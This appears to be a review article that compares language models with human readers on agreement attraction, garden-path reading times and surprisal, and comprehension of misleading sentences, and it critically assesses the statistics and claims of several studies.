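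| Human finding | LSTMs | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors after singular subjects cause more errors than singular attractors after plural subjects | yes | yes |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases cause more errors than attractors in relative clauses | no | no |
| In "the threat to the president of the company", "president" is a stronger attractor than "company" | reversed | yes |
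| People use more plural verbs after "the boy or the girls" than after "the boys or the girl" | yes, but weaker | yes, but weaker |
| People use more plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "the gang near the motorcycles" | no | no |
| "Girls" is a stronger attractor in "the waitress who sat near the girls" than in "the waitress who sat the girls" | no | yes |
| "Musicians" makes the wrong verb easier to read in "the musicians who the reviewer praise", but doesn't make the right verb harder | mostly | no |

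The third row separates two kinds of distance from the verb. "Company" is closer in word order, but "president" is closer in the sentence structure because "of the company" is part of the phrase about the president. People and GPT-2 were more affected by structural closeness, and the LSTMs by closeness in word order.

GPT-2 made far fewer agreement errors than the LSTMs. On the demo tape sentences, its error rate was between 1.2% and 7.7%, depending on the condition, while people stayed below 15% and the LSTMs often exceeded 50% when there was an attractor. GPT-2 reproduced two human findings that the LSTMs had missed but failed to reproduce one that they had captured, so its errors were not consistently more human-like. The LSTMs' errors also depended on their training text. LSTMs trained only on the Wall Street Journal made more errors with attractors in relative clauses than in prepositional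 phrases, the opposite of the human pattern, whereas LSTMs trained on Wikipedia showed no difference.

### One sentence in eight versions

Von der Malsburg and Padó ran the fullest test so far, on eleven transformers from four families. The models have between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The GPT models learned mainly from English, while the Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 models are multilingual.

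Von der Malsburg and Padó criticize earlier studies of transformers mainly for testing only sentences in which people show attraction. Suppose a model assigns "were" a higher probability after "The slogan on the posters" than after "The slogan on the poster". This could be attraction, but "posters" might also make any verb more predictable. To tell the difference, researchers have to include conditions in which attraction should have no effect, and check that the verb's probability stays the same there.

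This is one of their sentences in all eight versions, with an asterisk for the ungrammatical ones. The surprisals follow from their regression results and are averages over all eleven models and 24 sets of sentences like this one:

| Sentence | Surprisal of the verb (bits) |
|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed… | 5.5 |
| The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed… | 5.4 |
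| *The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly were designed… | 12.7 |
| *The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed… | 10.4 |
| The slogans on the posters unsurprisingly were designed… | 5.6 |
| The slogans on the poster unsurprisingly were designed… | 5.5 |
| *The slogans on the posters unsurprisingly was designed… | 11.2 |
| *The slogans on the poster unsurprisingly was designed… | 10.8 |

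After a singular subject, the plural attractor lowers the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits, which raises its probability from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 1,300. All eleven models showed this effect.

The last two rows show the one notable departure from the expected human pattern. After a plural subject, a singular attractor made the ungrammatical "was" slightly less surprising, and this effect was significant in nine of the eleven models. Von der Malsburg and Padó treat the effect as absent in people, but they mention two studies of sentence production that found it. Wagers and colleagues' reading experiments with prepositional phrases used only singular subjects, so they provide no reading times to compare with these two rows. Linzen and Leonard's participants made attraction errors after plural subjects in all three versions of their task, though fewer than after singular subjects. The models'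 effect after plural subjects was also smaller, about a sixth the size of the main one, so it may be consistent with human behavior.

The models' success on the grammatical sentences is less impressive than it looks, because surprisal is logarithmic. Even if the whole rise in the probability of "were" came at the expense of "was", the surprisal of "was" would increase by only 0.04 bits. The logarithm can produce this asymmetry between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences whatever causes the errors, so in a model the asymmetry is not evidence against faulty storage of the subject's number. Arehalli and Linzen saw a similar asymmetry in their LSTMs and took it as evidence that faulty storage could not be the only cause of the errors, as Wagers and colleagues had done with people.

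### The same test with relative clauses

Von der Malsburg and Padó's other experiment used 48 sets of sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the attractor, "marines", comes before the subject, "officer". They believed nobody had tested transformers on this construction, although Arehalli and Linzen had run GPT-2 small on the same materials. GPT-2 small showed no reliable attraction overall, but showed some when they analysed only the singular subjects.

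This table gives the average change in the verb's surprisal when the attractor differs in number from the subject:

| Subject | Verb | People | Prepositional phrase (bits) | Relative clause (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | grammatical | no effect | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| singular | ungrammatical | easier | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| plural | grammatical | no effect | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| plural | ungrammatical | no effect | −0.4 | −0.5 |

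No model reproduced the full human pattern for relative clauses. The models outside the XGLM family assigned lower surprisal to the ungrammatical "want" after "The marines who the officer" than after "The marine who the officer", which matches human behavior. For the grammatical "wants", changing "marine" to "marines" raised surprisal in some models, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. Ten of the eleven models also assigned lower surprisal to the grammatical "want" in "The marine who the officers want" than in the same sentence with "marines". Theories of attraction predict the opposite difference, if any, because "marine" doesn't match "want". Von der Malsburg and Padó call these results "chaotic" and conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

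Some of the disorder probably has nothing to do with agreement. After "officers", a singular "marine" makes both "want" and "wants" less surprising, whereas attraction should favour one form over the other. Subtracting the surprisal of the right verb from that of the wrong one removes any effect the two forms share. It also gives a fairer comparison with people, because Wagers and colleagues measured how much an attractor reduces the slowdown caused by the wrong verb. By this measure, the average attraction effect in relative clauses is 1.0 bits after singular subjects, with no reliable effect after plural ones, the same asymmetry that people show.

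The models' effect in relative clauses is still too weak compared with the human one. The same subtraction gives 2.3 bits for prepositional phrases, so the models' effect falls by more than half in relative clauses. In Wagers and colleagues' reading times, it falls only from about 65 milliseconds to 50. An average can also resemble human results when few of the individual models do, and the models still disagree about individual conditions.

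Von der Malsburg and Padó consider several objections to their conclusion, including that the experiments they simulated were small, with 46 and 60 participants and a few dozen sets of sentences. They reply that if there were too few sentences, only about 5% of their statistical tests should have been significant, by chance, but 50% were for prepositional phrases and 68% were for relative clauses. They add that models need fewer sentences than people because models don't get tired or distracted. This is convincing about the models, but it doesn't establish that people show no effect in the other conditions. If 2.3 bits correspond to 65 milliseconds, the models' small effect for plural subjects in prepositional phrases would amount to about 10 milliseconds in people, which experiments of this size could easily miss.

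Another objection is that the two constructions use different verbs. The prepositional-phrase sentences use "was" and "were", whereas the relative clauses use rarer verbs like "want", whose surprisal averages 11.2 bits even in grammatical sentences. The models' estimates may be less reliable for these verbs. Von der Malsburg and Padó reply that larger models should then match people better. But the Gemma models, which include the largest of the eleven, deviated most from people, and the GPT models came closest.

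That could instead mean that multilingual training makes models less human. Von der Malsburg and Padó saw no sign of this in the prepositional-phrase sentences, but they think it is worth testing. Their data can't separate the effects of size and multilingual training because they tested only one monolingual family, whose models are also fairly small. The effect of the verbs would be easier to test. Researchers could put a common auxiliary in the relative clause, as in "The marines who the officer have promoted", and see whether the models still disagree.

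Whichever explanation is right, a model's success with prepositional phrases does not reliably predict its success with relative clauses. Someone who tested only the slogan sentences would have concluded that all eleven models handle agreement much as people do. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that success might not carry over because models may predict verbs from specific patterns or surface rules instead of a general rule of agreement.

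### Distance from the verb

In the slogan sentences the attractor is always close to the verb. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, compared sentences like these:

- The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs.
- The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs.

They analysed judgments from 34 people, who saw the sentences one word at a time, and tested two models. The first was GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities it gave to "climb" and "climbs". The second was a version of Google's T5 that was trained to correct grammar and could see the whole sentence. When the attractor was next to the verb, both models did little better than chance, while people mostly gave the right answer.

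For both people and T5, the attractor's number mattered more when it was close to the verb, but the researchers found opposite reasons for this when they separated the conditions. T5 did worse when a nearby attractor matched the wrong verb, as in "The writers who like the happy young editor cries", where "editor cries" is grammatical on its own. People made about as many errors on such sentences whether the attractor was near or far. Distance affected them when the attractor clashed with the wrong verb, as in "The writers who like the happy young editors cries", where the clash in "editors cries" seems to have helped them notice the error.

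The models' poor scores may be partly due to the choice of sentences. Zacharopoulos and colleagues kept only sentences that were less predictable than the median according to their GPT model, which may have made the task unusually hard for it. GPT-2 small, an even smaller model, had an error rate of at most 7.7% on the demo tape sentences, some of which also have an attractor next to the verb and inside a relative clause. The demo tape sentences used "is" and "are" rather than verbs like "climbs", which gives some support to the idea that rarer verbs cause the errors.

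### Nouns whose forms look alike

In English, a plural attractor nearly always looks plural, so it's hard to tell whether readers respond to its grammatical number or only to its form. Researchers can separate the two in Russian, where nouns change form according to their role in the sentence (their case) and some of these forms coincide. After the Russian preposition meaning "for", the singular of "party" is *večerinki*, which is also the plural subject form ("parties"). The plural after the same preposition is *večerinok*, which can't be a subject.

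Slioussar (2018) found that Russian speakers made more attraction errors with the singular *večerinki* ("party") than with the plural *večerinok*. The singular form attracted a plural verb, as in "The room for the party were", because it looked like a plural subject. Cue-based retrieval can accommodate this if readers store a noun with every feature its form could express.

Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues (2024), in *Of Models and Men*, tested Slioussar's sentences on ruGPT-3.5, a Russian model with 13 billion parameters, and on ruBERT, a smaller model trained to fill in missing words. Both showed ordinary attraction with nouns whose plural looks like a plural subject. For nouns like *večerinki*, they report that ruGPT-3.5 followed the form more than the grammatical number, as people do, while the result for ruBERT was inconclusive. They call this finding preliminary, and the evidence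 for it is weak because their analysis estimated a single effect of a singular attractor on all verbs, grammatical or not. A singular noun that made every verb slightly more probable would give the same result without any attraction.

In a later study, *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, Turk and Neu (2026) used Slioussar's design with a much smaller Russian GPT model and did not find the effect. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 0.54 for nouns whose plural looks like a plural subject, but by only 0.04 for nouns like *večerinki*, where people show the reverse. Turk and Neu suggest that models may be better than people at using the rest of the sentence to work out what an ambiguous form means. The two studies used models of very different sizes and different statistics, so comparing them doesn't show whether larger models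 are more easily misled by form.

Turk and Neu also tested three other languages, with mixed results:

- In German, people make more errors with "die Demonstrationen" ("the demonstrations"), which could be a subject, than with "den Demonstrationen", which couldn't. The model showed about the same attraction for both (0.60 and 0.66). The paper's abstract counts German as a success, but these numbers don't support that.
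- In English, people make more errors with a plural "gardens" in "the statue in the elf's gardens" than with a plural "elves'" in "the statue in the elves' garden". GPT-2 small agreed. Making "garden" plural lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.0, and making "elf's" plural lowered it by 0.54. But "garden" is also the noun nearest the verb, so a simple preference for recent nouns would predict the same difference.
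- In Turkish, ambiguous forms don't affect how often people make attraction errors, and they made no clear difference to the model. The model's estimates were very uncertain, though, and gave only weak evidence of any attraction at all.

### Commas, discourse and instruction tuning

Human attraction also depends on how important the attractor is to what the sentence is about. An earlier human study by Kim and Xiang used sentences like these, with and without the commas:

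- The waitress(,) who sat near the girls(,) were unhappy.
- The musicians(,) who the reviewer praise highly(,) will win a Grammy.

Without commas, people show attraction in both sentences. Adding commas turns the relative clause into a side comment, which removes the attraction in the waitress sentence, apparently because readers have set the comment aside by the time they reach "were". In the musicians sentence the attraction remains, because "musicians" is still the topic when readers reach "praise".

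Kim and Davis (2025), in *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects*, tested 25 models with up to 13 billion parameters on these sentences. All 25 showed attraction when there were no commas. Only four also responded to the commas as people do in both sentences: GPT-2 small, two GPT-Neo models and a small model trained on dialogue. Most of the others showed attraction with or without commas. Three dialogue models showed no attraction in either sentence once commas were added.

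Kim and Davis suggest that training on dialogue teaches models something about which parts of a sentence matter, and four of the five dialogue models did pass the test on the waitress sentence. But the results for individual models look erratic. GPT-Neo passed both tests at 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters but failed one of them at 1.3 billion. With 25 models and pass-or-fail scores, a few human-looking patterns could easily arise by chance.

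Six of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow requests, as in a chatbot. This training didn't make their behavior more human-like. All six showed attraction in the waitress sentence despite the commas, as did five of the six corresponding base models, which had only learned to predict text. The sixth base model responded to the commas correctly.

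Kim and Davis also tested the grammatical versions, such as "The waitress who sat near the girls was unhappy", where Kim and Xiang had found no effect in people. Each of the 25 models showed an effect of the attractor in at least one grammatical condition. This includes the GPT-2 models, which were trained mainly on English, so multilingual training can't fully explain why models show effects where people don't.

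This test may be too strict. A model failed if its average effect in any grammatical condition was statistically distinguishable from zero. Because a model gives the same probabilities every time, even a tiny effect can be distinguishable from zero, whereas a human effect of the same size would be hidden by the noise in reading times. For a model, comparing the size of the effect in grammatical sentences with that of the attraction effect is more informative. In von der Malsburg and Padó's data for singular subjects, the effect on grammatical verbs was about a twentieth of the attraction effect with prepositional phrases and about an eighth with relative clauses. Only plural subjects in relative clauses showed an effect on grammatical verbs nearly as large as attraction.

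## Reading times on garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences contain no wrong word for a model to give too much probability to, as it does in an agreement error, so researchers compare models with people by how hard each word is to process. They can convert surprisal into milliseconds to check whether a model predicts how much people slow down as well as where.

### The three standard constructions

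Most studies use three constructions. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) illustrates them with sentences about a girl and a lamb. Adding the bracketed words or comma gives the unambiguous control sentence.

| Construction | Example | Initial reading | Grammatical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative (MV/RR) | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | The girl fed the lamb | Somebody fed the lamb to the girl |
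| Noun phrase or sentential complement (NP/S) | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | The girl came across the lamb | The girl learned something about the lamb |
| Noun phrase or zero complement (NP/Z) | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb stayed calm |

"Zero" means that the verb has no object. The sentence about the man and the deer is an NP/Z sentence, and "The horse raced past the barn fell" is an MV/RR sentence. In all three examples here, the disambiguating word is "remained".

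Language models show garden-path effects. Van Schijndel and Linzen demonstrated this for LSTMs in 2018. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) examined what the effect depends on, using 32 sets of NP/Z sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". All four networks tested assigned higher surprisal to "took off" when there was no comma after "scratched".

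They then replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object, so nobody should misread the sentence. This reduced the effect in two LSTMs trained on large corpora, but made no reliable difference in two networks trained on about a million words. The small networks may have learned only that a comma often comes before a new clause. So a garden-path effect doesn't by itself show that a model took "the vet" as the object of "scratched".

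### Converting bits into milliseconds

Showing that a model slows down in the right place is easier than showing that it slows down by the right amount. The usual method for testing the amount comes from van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*. Participants in these experiments read ordinary filler sentences mixed in with the garden-path sentences, and the method uses both:

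1. Compute the model's surprisal for every word in both kinds of sentence.
2. Using only the filler sentences, fit a regression that predicts reading time from surprisal and from other properties of a word, such as its length, frequency and position. Include the preceding words too, because difficulty often shows up late.
3. Use this regression to predict reading times in the garden-path sentences and their controls.
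4. Subtract the control from the garden-path sentence, and compare the predicted slowdown with the human one.

Under surprisal theory, each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time in every sentence. Researchers can test this on garden-path sentences because they fit the regression to filler sentences. If they fitted it to the garden-path sentences, the regression could make up for small differences in surprisal by assigning more milliseconds to each bit.

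Van Schijndel and Linzen use figures from earlier studies to show how large a difference in surprisal it would take to explain a garden-path effect. One study estimated that each bit of surprisal adds about 4 milliseconds to reading time, and another found a garden-path effect of 70 milliseconds for NP/Z sentences. For surprisal to explain that effect, the disambiguating word would need 70/4 = 17.5 more bits without the comma than with it, which means its probability would have to be about 185,000 times lower.

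Their LSTMs predicted a slowdown in all three constructions, but a smaller one than people showed. They also predicted more difficulty for NP/S than for NP/Z sentences, the reverse of the human order. But only 73 people read the MV/RR sentences and 224 read the other two types, too few to establish how the three constructions rank in difficulty.

### Two thousand readers

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 2,000 participants in a self-paced reading task. In each of its 24 sets of sentences, all three constructions share the disambiguating word and the two words after it, so those words can't explain differences between constructions. Each participant read only four sentences of each type, which limited how used to that type they could get.

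The effect was largest on the word after the disambiguating word. People slowed down there by 202 milliseconds in MV/RR sentences, 150 in NP/Z and 64 in NP/S. For MV/RR sentences, GPT-2 small predicted a slowdown of 7.1 milliseconds and an LSTM predicted 6.6.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen give a simplified version of the calculation. In MV/RR sentences, GPT-2's surprisal over the disambiguating word and the next two words is about 4 bits higher than in the controls. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read those three words, nearly 40 times the predicted slowdown.

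Other papers say that surprisal predicts between a tenth and a thirtieth of the human slowdown. Those figures also come from Huang and colleagues, but they concern only the word after the disambiguating word, where the human effect was about 31 times the predicted one for MV/RR sentences and 10 times for NP/S. Yoshida and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that GPT-2 small predicted 7% of the human slowdown for MV/RR, 15% for NP/Z and 19% for NP/S, so the human effect was 5 to 14 times the predicted one. They excluded reading times above 3 seconds, while Huang and colleagues kept those up to 7 seconds, and the lower cutoff probably made the human effect smaller.

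*A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) also found that models predict smaller slowdowns than humans show, using a different task, the Maze, in which readers choose between the real next word and an unsuitable one. The predicted slowdowns had to be multiplied by 4 for GPT-2 and by 23 for an LSTM before most of them fell within the range of human results. The factor therefore depends on the model, the task and the analysis, but the predicted slowdowns are always too small.

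The models also get the order of difficulty wrong. Huang and colleagues found that both models predicted similar slowdowns for all three constructions. In Yoshida and colleagues' analysis, GPT-2 small predicted the most difficulty for NP/Z sentences, although people have the most trouble with MV/RR. The wrong order is a more serious problem than the size of the predictions. If people slowed down more per bit of surprisal than the filler sentences suggest, multiplying every prediction by the same number would correct the size but not the order.

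Huang and colleagues also tested sentences with agreement errors, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately", which slowed people down by 57 milliseconds. The models predicted a slowdown of 8 milliseconds, much the same as for MV/RR sentences. But MV/RR sentences, which are grammatical, slowed people more than three times as much as the agreement errors did. One explanation is that readers can repair a garden-path sentence, which takes time, but can dismiss "stops" as a typing error.

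### Two explanations of the shortfall

The shortfall could mean that readers also spend time on something else, such as reanalysis, or that models' probabilities differ from people's. Huang and colleagues note that both could be true. Under the second explanation, a reader might consider "remained" almost impossible after "The girl fed the lamb", while GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability.

Under the second explanation, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds would require a difference of 150 bits over the three words at GPT-2's rate of 2 milliseconds per bit, while GPT-2 gives about 4 bits. A model whose probabilities also differed from GPT-2's in ordinary sentences would have its own rate, so the same slowdown could correspond to fewer bits. The version of GPT-2 that Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned on human reading times is such a model, though its success doesn't establish that people's expectations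 resemble the model's probabilities.

A third possibility is that reading time rises faster than linearly with surprisal. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* by comparing words with the same surprisal in filler and garden-path sentences. When GPT-2 gave a word a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits and readers went back to earlier words, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in filler sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No curve relating reading time to GPT-2's surprisal can fit both averages, because the surprisal is the same.

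### When readers go back

The same study offers the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations. In self-paced reading, people cannot go back, so every kind of difficulty shows up as a delay before the next key press. Timkey, Huang and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' materials but tracked the eyes of 368 people who could see the whole sentence. This let them distinguish between times when a reader continued past the disambiguating word and times when the reader went back.

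They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, from models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each measure of eye movement, they worked out the effect of a bit from the filler sentences, as in the earlier studies. These are the averages for the disambiguating word across the three constructions:

| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
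| Increase in how often readers go back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time on the word before going back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Extra time before getting past the word, when readers go back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept going, surprisal predicted roughly the right slowdown, but it greatly underpredicted how often they went back and how long they then spent rereading. The results were similar for sentences like "The bus driver who the kids followed", which are harder than "The bus driver who followed the kids". At "the", readers took 17 milliseconds longer before moving forward, close to the 14 predicted by GPT-2. But they went back 109% more often than in the easier sentence, while the largest predicted increase was 36%.

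Timkey, Huang and colleagues conclude that models' expectations are probably close to people's, and that failing to fit a word into the sentence slows readers down beyond the effect of how unexpected the word is. They leave open what causes this extra slowdown. Readers might be rebuilding the structure, resolving a conflict between two interpretations, or having trouble retrieving earlier words from memory.

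If people gave "remained" a far lower probability than models do, they would probably slow down more even when they kept reading. But readers' expectations may vary from one occasion to the next, and they may go back when the word surprises them most. They would then keep reading only when their expectations happened to be close to the model's. The match is also loose, since the human effect of 17 milliseconds could plausibly be anything from 6 to 27, and on the word after the disambiguating word in MV/RR sentences, the human effect was three times GPT-2's prediction.

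Even so, extra processing effort seems the better explanation. Timkey, Huang and colleagues calculated how large a difference in surprisal would account for the time spent rereading. Even at the highest rate in their data, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, a difference of about 34 bits would be needed to reach the low end of the human effect on the word after the disambiguating word. The model with that rate assigned no word in the experimental sentences a surprisal above 25 bits.

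### Separating structure from words

A word can be surprising because of its grammatical role or because of its meaning. "Remained" is unexpected after "The girl fed the lamb" mainly because it is a verb, but ordinary surprisal also reflects how likely "remained" is compared with other verbs. If people slow down mainly because of the grammatical structure, a measure that ignores which verb appears might fit their reading times better.

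*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) does this with supertags, detailed grammatical labels that specify, for example, whether a verb takes an object. A model predicts the next word's supertag before seeing the word, and then updates the prediction. If q(x) is the probability of supertag x before the word and p(x) is its probability afterwards,

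syntactic surprisal = −log₂ Σ p(x) q(x)

If a word has a supertag that the model had given a probability of 0.02, its syntactic surprisal is 5.6 bits, whichever word it is. Syntactic surprisal usually predicted larger garden-path effects than ordinary surprisal did, but the predicted effects were still far smaller than the human ones.

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) points out a flaw in this measure. If a model assigns two supertags equal probability both before and after processing the word, the word has provided no information about the structure, yet the formula gives one bit. Supertags also apply to one word at a time, so "remained" can't change the model's analysis of "fed", even though an MV/RR sentence requires that change.

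Their alternative is to measure how much a word changes the probabilities of complete sentence structures. This resembles Levy's derivation of surprisal, in which the difficulty of a word is the size of the update it forces. But Levy's structures include the words themselves, which is why the size of the update reduces to surprisal. Zhou and colleagues use trees without words, so the reduction no longer holds. If they measure the update with relative entropy, as Levy did, then

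surprisal = update to the structure + remaining surprisal of the word

The second term is the surprise that remains after accounting for the word's effect on the structure. "The dog chased the table" is more surprising than "The dog chased the cat", but the two have the same structure, so nearly all the difference is in the second term. Zhou and colleagues keep only the first term and also test versions of it that give more weight to large changes in the most probable trees.

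They computed the probabilities with a parser they trained on sentences with hand-annotated structures. Its predictions reproduced the human order of difficulty, with MV/RR hardest and NP/S easiest. Syntactic surprisal correctly predicted that NP/S would be easiest but didn't separate the other two, and ordinary surprisal predicted that MV/RR would be about as easy as NP/S. The versions that gave more weight to the most probable trees came closest to the human slowdown.

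The new measure still underpredicted the slowdown, even when Zhou and colleagues fitted it to the garden-path sentences. It also did no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a construction were hardest. It did rank the three constructions correctly, but this is modest evidence because there are only six possible rankings. The evidence is weaker still because other ways of drawing the trees and measuring the change often failed to reproduce the ranking in preliminary tests.

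*An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension* (2024) also reproduces the relative sizes of the three effects in Huang and colleagues' data. In that model, reading time depends on how strongly possible interpretations compete, given prior expectations and how well each interpretation fits the words. Both results suggest that the differences between constructions relate to revising one's interpretation of the sentence, which next-word probabilities reflect only indirectly.

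### Larger models and earlier layers

Better language models don't close the gap. GPT-2 small predicts reading times on ordinary text better than GPT-3 does. This fits a wider trend that Oh and Schuler reported in 2023, in which larger transformers predict reading times less accurately. One explanation is that large models predict rare words better than people do, so these words have low surprisal in the model even though people read them slowly.

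Timkey, Huang and colleagues found the same trend for garden-path sentences. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller effects, further from those seen in humans. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen restricted models to fewer possible structures at a time, which increased the effects but left them far smaller than in humans.

These comparisons all use the probabilities from a model's last layer. According to Timkey, Huang and colleagues, Kuribayashi and colleagues also calculated surprisal from earlier layers. They took the internal state after an intermediate layer and applied the step that normally turns the final state into probabilities. Surprisal from earlier layers better predicted early measures of reading, and surprisal from later layers better predicted later ones. A large model may therefore contain information that matches human reading better than its final output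 does.

Timkey, Huang and colleagues doubt that this would explain rereading, because the later layers that best predict late measures probably behave much like the last layer, which they had already tested. They have not tested this prediction on garden-path sentences. If some layer did fit better, that would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a large model has dozens of layers and researchers can pick the one that fits best.

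### What the size of the effect says about mechanism

Models and people both have trouble at "remained", but this is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Even a simple rule that a noun after a verb is probably that verb's object would predict the difficulty, because the noun then seems unavailable as the subject of "remained".

The size and order of the effects are evidence that the surprisal current models calculate does not account for all of people's difficulty. The eye-tracking results suggest that models capture the part of human processing that depends on what readers expect next, and that readers do further work when those expectations fail.

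The shortfall shows that surprisal at the disambiguating word is a poor measure of reanalysis in people, but it leaves open whether models do anything similar. Any reanalysis in a transformer would happen at "remained" or later, too late to affect that word's surprisal. It also wouldn't take extra time, because a standard transformer runs the same sequence of layers for every token. A more direct test is to give the model the whole sentence and then ask it whether the girl fed the lamb.

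## Comprehension questions after misleading sentences

Surprisal and reading times measure how hard a sentence is at a particular word, while a comprehension question tests the meaning a reader has settled on by the end. A reader can struggle at "ran" and still work out the right meaning, or read it easily and keep the wrong one.

### Misreadings that outlast the sentence

The standard experiment comes from *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001). Participants read sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then answered a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The experimenters counted "no" as correct. *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from these experiments in which people answered "yes" about 60% of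 the time, but answered "Did the deer run into the woods?" correctly nearly 90% of the time.

Christianson and colleagues conclude from these answers that readers often repair a garden-path sentence only partly, giving "ran" the subject it needs but still believing that the man hunted the deer. This interpretation is "good enough" to satisfy them. Most researchers had assumed that readers either repair the sentence completely or fail to make sense of it. Neither would produce these answers, because after a complete repair readers would know only that the man was hunting something, and after a failure they wouldn't be so sure that the deer ran. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, attribute the misreading to competition between two structures for the same sentence.

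A simpler explanation is that readers guess that a man hunting near a deer is probably hunting it. Christianson and colleagues accepted that some people answer "yes" for this reason, so they looked for more "yes" answers than this guess would produce. One of their control sentences was "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" cannot be the object of "hunted". This control isn't ideal, because mentioning a pheasant also makes readers less likely to guess that the man hunted the deer. Other experiments changed the order of the clauses or added a comma. With the comma, correct answers rose from 35% to 73%.

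Christianson and colleagues also found more wrong answers when the misread phrase was longer ("the deer that was brown and graceful"). A longer phrase gives readers more time to commit to the wrong structure, but it shouldn't make it more likely that the man was hunting the deer.

### The same questions for language models

Li and colleagues split each of 24 garden-path sentences into five chunks and asked GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa the comprehension question after each chunk. Without a comma, none of the models switched to "no" after the disambiguating word. With a comma, three of the four were more accurate at the end of the sentence, as people are, and LLaMA-2's accuracy was close to people's.

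Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) made a larger comparison in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*. They wrote or borrowed 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunted", and varied whether the noun was a plausible object ("deer") or an implausible one ("child"). Another 24 sets used verbs like "washed" or "dropped", which have a complete meaning without an object. For example, "the boy washed" means that he washed himself. Every garden-path sentence had a control with the clauses reversed, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".

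Ten people answered each question. Each person saw only one test sentence, one word at a time, and had five seconds to answer. The models came from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. They received the whole sentence and the question, after a few solved examples that contained no garden paths. This table compares people with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, by the percentage of correct answers:

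| Garden-path sentence | People | People, control | Gemma | Gemma, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13 | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | 48 | 56 | 36 | 55 |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | 30 | 64 | 20 | 46 |

Both did worse on garden-path sentences than on controls, and worse when the noun was a plausible object. For both, the drop on garden-path sentences was largest with verbs like "washed". Many of the other models showed the same trends, and the stronger models showed them more clearly. Even the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 78%.

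Amouyal and colleagues also ranked the individual sentences by difficulty for people and for each model. In every family, larger models' rankings were closer to the human ranking, and OLMo-7B's ranking moved closer during training. Instruction tuning made little difference. Agreement on individual sentences is better evidence of similarity than the six averages in the table, which any system that used both plausibility and word order might put in roughly the right order. But the nouns also vary in plausibility from sentence to sentence, so larger models may match people better only because they have learned more about what people hunt, wash and stir.

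### Other reasons to answer yes

The control sentences show how much plausibility matters. After "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which nobody should misread, people gave the wrong answer 80% of the time. The garden-path version lowered accuracy by only about 6 more points, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. So most of the wrong answers about the best-known sentence in this literature probably have nothing to do with its structure. Amouyal and colleagues point out that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", which wasn't an option.

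Verbs like "washed" provide a better test because "no" is clearly the right answer. With these verbs, the garden path lowered people's accuracy by 33 points and Gemma's by 26.

Implausible sentences can also produce human-like errors, even without a garden path. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini calculations to do while they answered questions about sentences like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". The calculations widened the accuracy gap between plausible sentences and implausible ones like this.

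A tendency to say yes is another possible cause, because "no" was the correct answer to every question about the misreading. People got 95% of the simple questions right, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but this doesn't rule out the tendency, because the correct answer to those was always yes. Li and colleagues' preliminary check, in which all four models passed questions of this kind, has the same problem.

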